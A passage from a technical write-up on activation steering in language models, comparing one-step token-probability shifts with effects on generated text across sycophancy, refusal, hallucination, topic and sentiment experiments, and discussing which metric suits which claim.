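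| Behaviour | Negative steering | Unsteered | Positive steering | Directional part | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The split is approximate because the positive and negative steering strengths could differ. Even so, the three behaviours responded differently. Positive steering increased sycophancy and negative steering reduced it, as intended. Negative steering also reduced refusal, but positive steering didn't increase it. Both increased hallucination by about the same amount, which looks more like general disruption than control.

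Raj also tested the hallucination vectors, with the same frozen settings, on 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, and seven of the eight combinations of model and direction moved the intended way. The vectors worked on these new questions, so unfamiliar questions alone don't explain their failure in open-ended text. This is strong evidence that success in one format doesn't guarantee success in the other, although Raj did not check the judge's grades against human ones.

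The grades also leave out some of the worst text. In Llama 3.1, negative refusal steering produced answers that hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts, and positive hallucination steering did so on 5 of 24. Raj removed those prompts from all three conditions before grading, which keeps the comparison paired but leaves these failures out of the averages.

LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, found an even larger gap between formats. They asked models whether each of 80 objects is found in the desert, and built a vector by subtracting the mean activation for "no" answers from the mean for "yes" answers. They made similar vectors for the ocean and for a short story about a man riding a desert animal in Egypt. They then asked the matching question about 12 unrelated objects, such as a piano and a calendar. At the best steering strength,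 each vector changed the answer from "no" to "yes" for 11 or 12 of the 12 objects in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

When the models wrote freely about neutral objects, steering raised the count of words such as "desert", "sand" and "sea" by at most two across 12 prompts. LeVi and colleagues call this a metric mismatch, because a keyword count requires the effect to last through 128 tokens in a format unlike the one used to build the vector.

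The vectors may also have raised the probability of the word "yes" more than that of text about the desert. The experimenters built them by contrasting "yes" with "no" and added them at the last layer, right before the unembedding matrix. A vector that favours "yes" would make the model more likely to answer that a piano is in the desert, but would be unlikely to add sand to a paragraph about pianos. This can't be the whole explanation, since a vector built in the same way from a question about malicious prompts didn't produce any "yes" answers. Asking whether a piano is *absent* from the desert would help separate the two effects. If steering still favours "yes", it is favouring the word over the claim that the piano is in the desert.

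The yes-or-no test also did not detect damage to the model's writing. With a vector as long as the typical activation, Gemma gave a clean "yes" for all 12 objects on the desert and ocean questions, but its free text broke down.

### Why one step and the full text differ

Sampling repeats a small shift many times. If a concept token has probability q at each of n positions, and the positions are independent, the chance that it appears at least once is

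1 − (1 − q)^n

Raising a token's probability q from 0.001 to 0.01 is a shift of 2.3 nats, but the token will still be absent from 99% of single samples. Over 100 independent positions with the same q, the chance that it appears at least once rises from 10% to 63%. Real positions aren't independent, and one mention of Paris often leads to another, so the text can change more than the first token suggests.

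Damage also accumulates across tokens. If steering gives each token a 2% chance of ruining the text beyond recovery, only about 13% of 100-token answers will avoid this damage. A test at the first token would find nothing wrong 98% of the time.

The text already written can also make steering less effective. The gap between the concept token and the top token changes at every position, while the push may stay roughly the same. After "My favourite city is", Paris is 3.0 nats behind London. Once the model has written "London, because I grew up near the", the gap between "Seine" and "Thames" might be 8 nats, and a push of 1.5 nats won't matter much. An answer will probably stay with whichever city it names first.

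This suggests that the first token should predict the text best when one word settles the subject, as in the London and Paris examples, and less well for flattery, which depends on many choices throughout an answer. None of these experiments directly measures the context's influence. But in Pres and colleagues' example of short-sighted steering, the model kept to the farsighted choice after opening with "As a farsighted individual", which fits the idea.

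Strong steering can also destroy the text it is supposed to change. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models as they summarized conversations, news and scientific papers. Moderate steering worked well for topic, sentiment and readability. In the smallest Llama model, for example, average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 rose steadily from −0.55 at a steering strength of −2 to −0.08 without steering and 0.79 at +2.

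Quality fell substantially at steering strengths beyond 2 in either direction. The models first made up facts that fitted the steering target, such as good news that wasn't in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target. In Llama 8B, the topic score rose up to a strength of 2, then fell at 5 as the text broke down. Quality fell less in the larger models under strong steering. A one-step score could keep rising even as the text breaks down, because a model that is about to repeat "Paris" over and over gives "Paris" a very high probability.

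Unlike in the failures above, steering did control free text in these summaries. Braun and colleagues built their vectors from pairs of ordinary texts that differed mainly in the target property, so no answer letters or "yes" tokens could influence the vectors. That may be partly why steering worked, but the tasks and behaviours differ too much from Raj's to be sure.

### Which measure suits which claim

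The output score and the change in token confidence are both suitable for narrowing a large set of features to a manageable one, because they take little compute and mistakes at this stage are easy to correct later. A low cut-off is safer than a high one, because a feature can affect one prompt and not another. It is also sensible to generate text with a random sample of the rejected features, to estimate how many useful ones the score missed. The experimenter should report how many concepts lost all their features, since an average over the remaining features leaves those concepts out.

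To show that adding a vector causes the model to favour Paris, the experimenter needs the contrast shift, controls and a fixed operating point. Generated text isn't necessary, and requiring a visible change in it would bring back the problem with answer flips. This evidence supports only a claim about token probabilities on the kind of prompt tested, and more is needed to show that the vector makes the model talk about Paris.

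For claims about deployed behaviour, the generated text is the main result. The experimenter should generate it with the prompts, sampling settings and length that users will encounter, and grade it with something other than the vector's own logit-lens tokens. They should grade unsteered text and text from random vectors the same way. Answers that never end or turn into repetition should count as failures, because users would receive them too.

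Token shifts help diagnose disappointing text. If the concept tokens gain 2 nats but the text doesn't change, they may have started too far below the likelier tokens, or later context may have undone the effect. The remedy is a different steering strength or layer. If the text changes but the concept tokens don't gain, the list of concept tokens may have missed the words the model uses, and the remedy is a better list and a new test.

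Anyone who wants to use a one-step shift in place of generated text has to show that the shift predicts the text. This requires measuring both for many vectors at the same operating points, with separate prompts and an independent grader, and checking the relationship on concepts that were not used to choose the score. The shift should also predict the text better than simpler measures such as KL divergence or the change in token confidence. If it doesn't, the experimenter may only be detecting which vectors disturb the model most.
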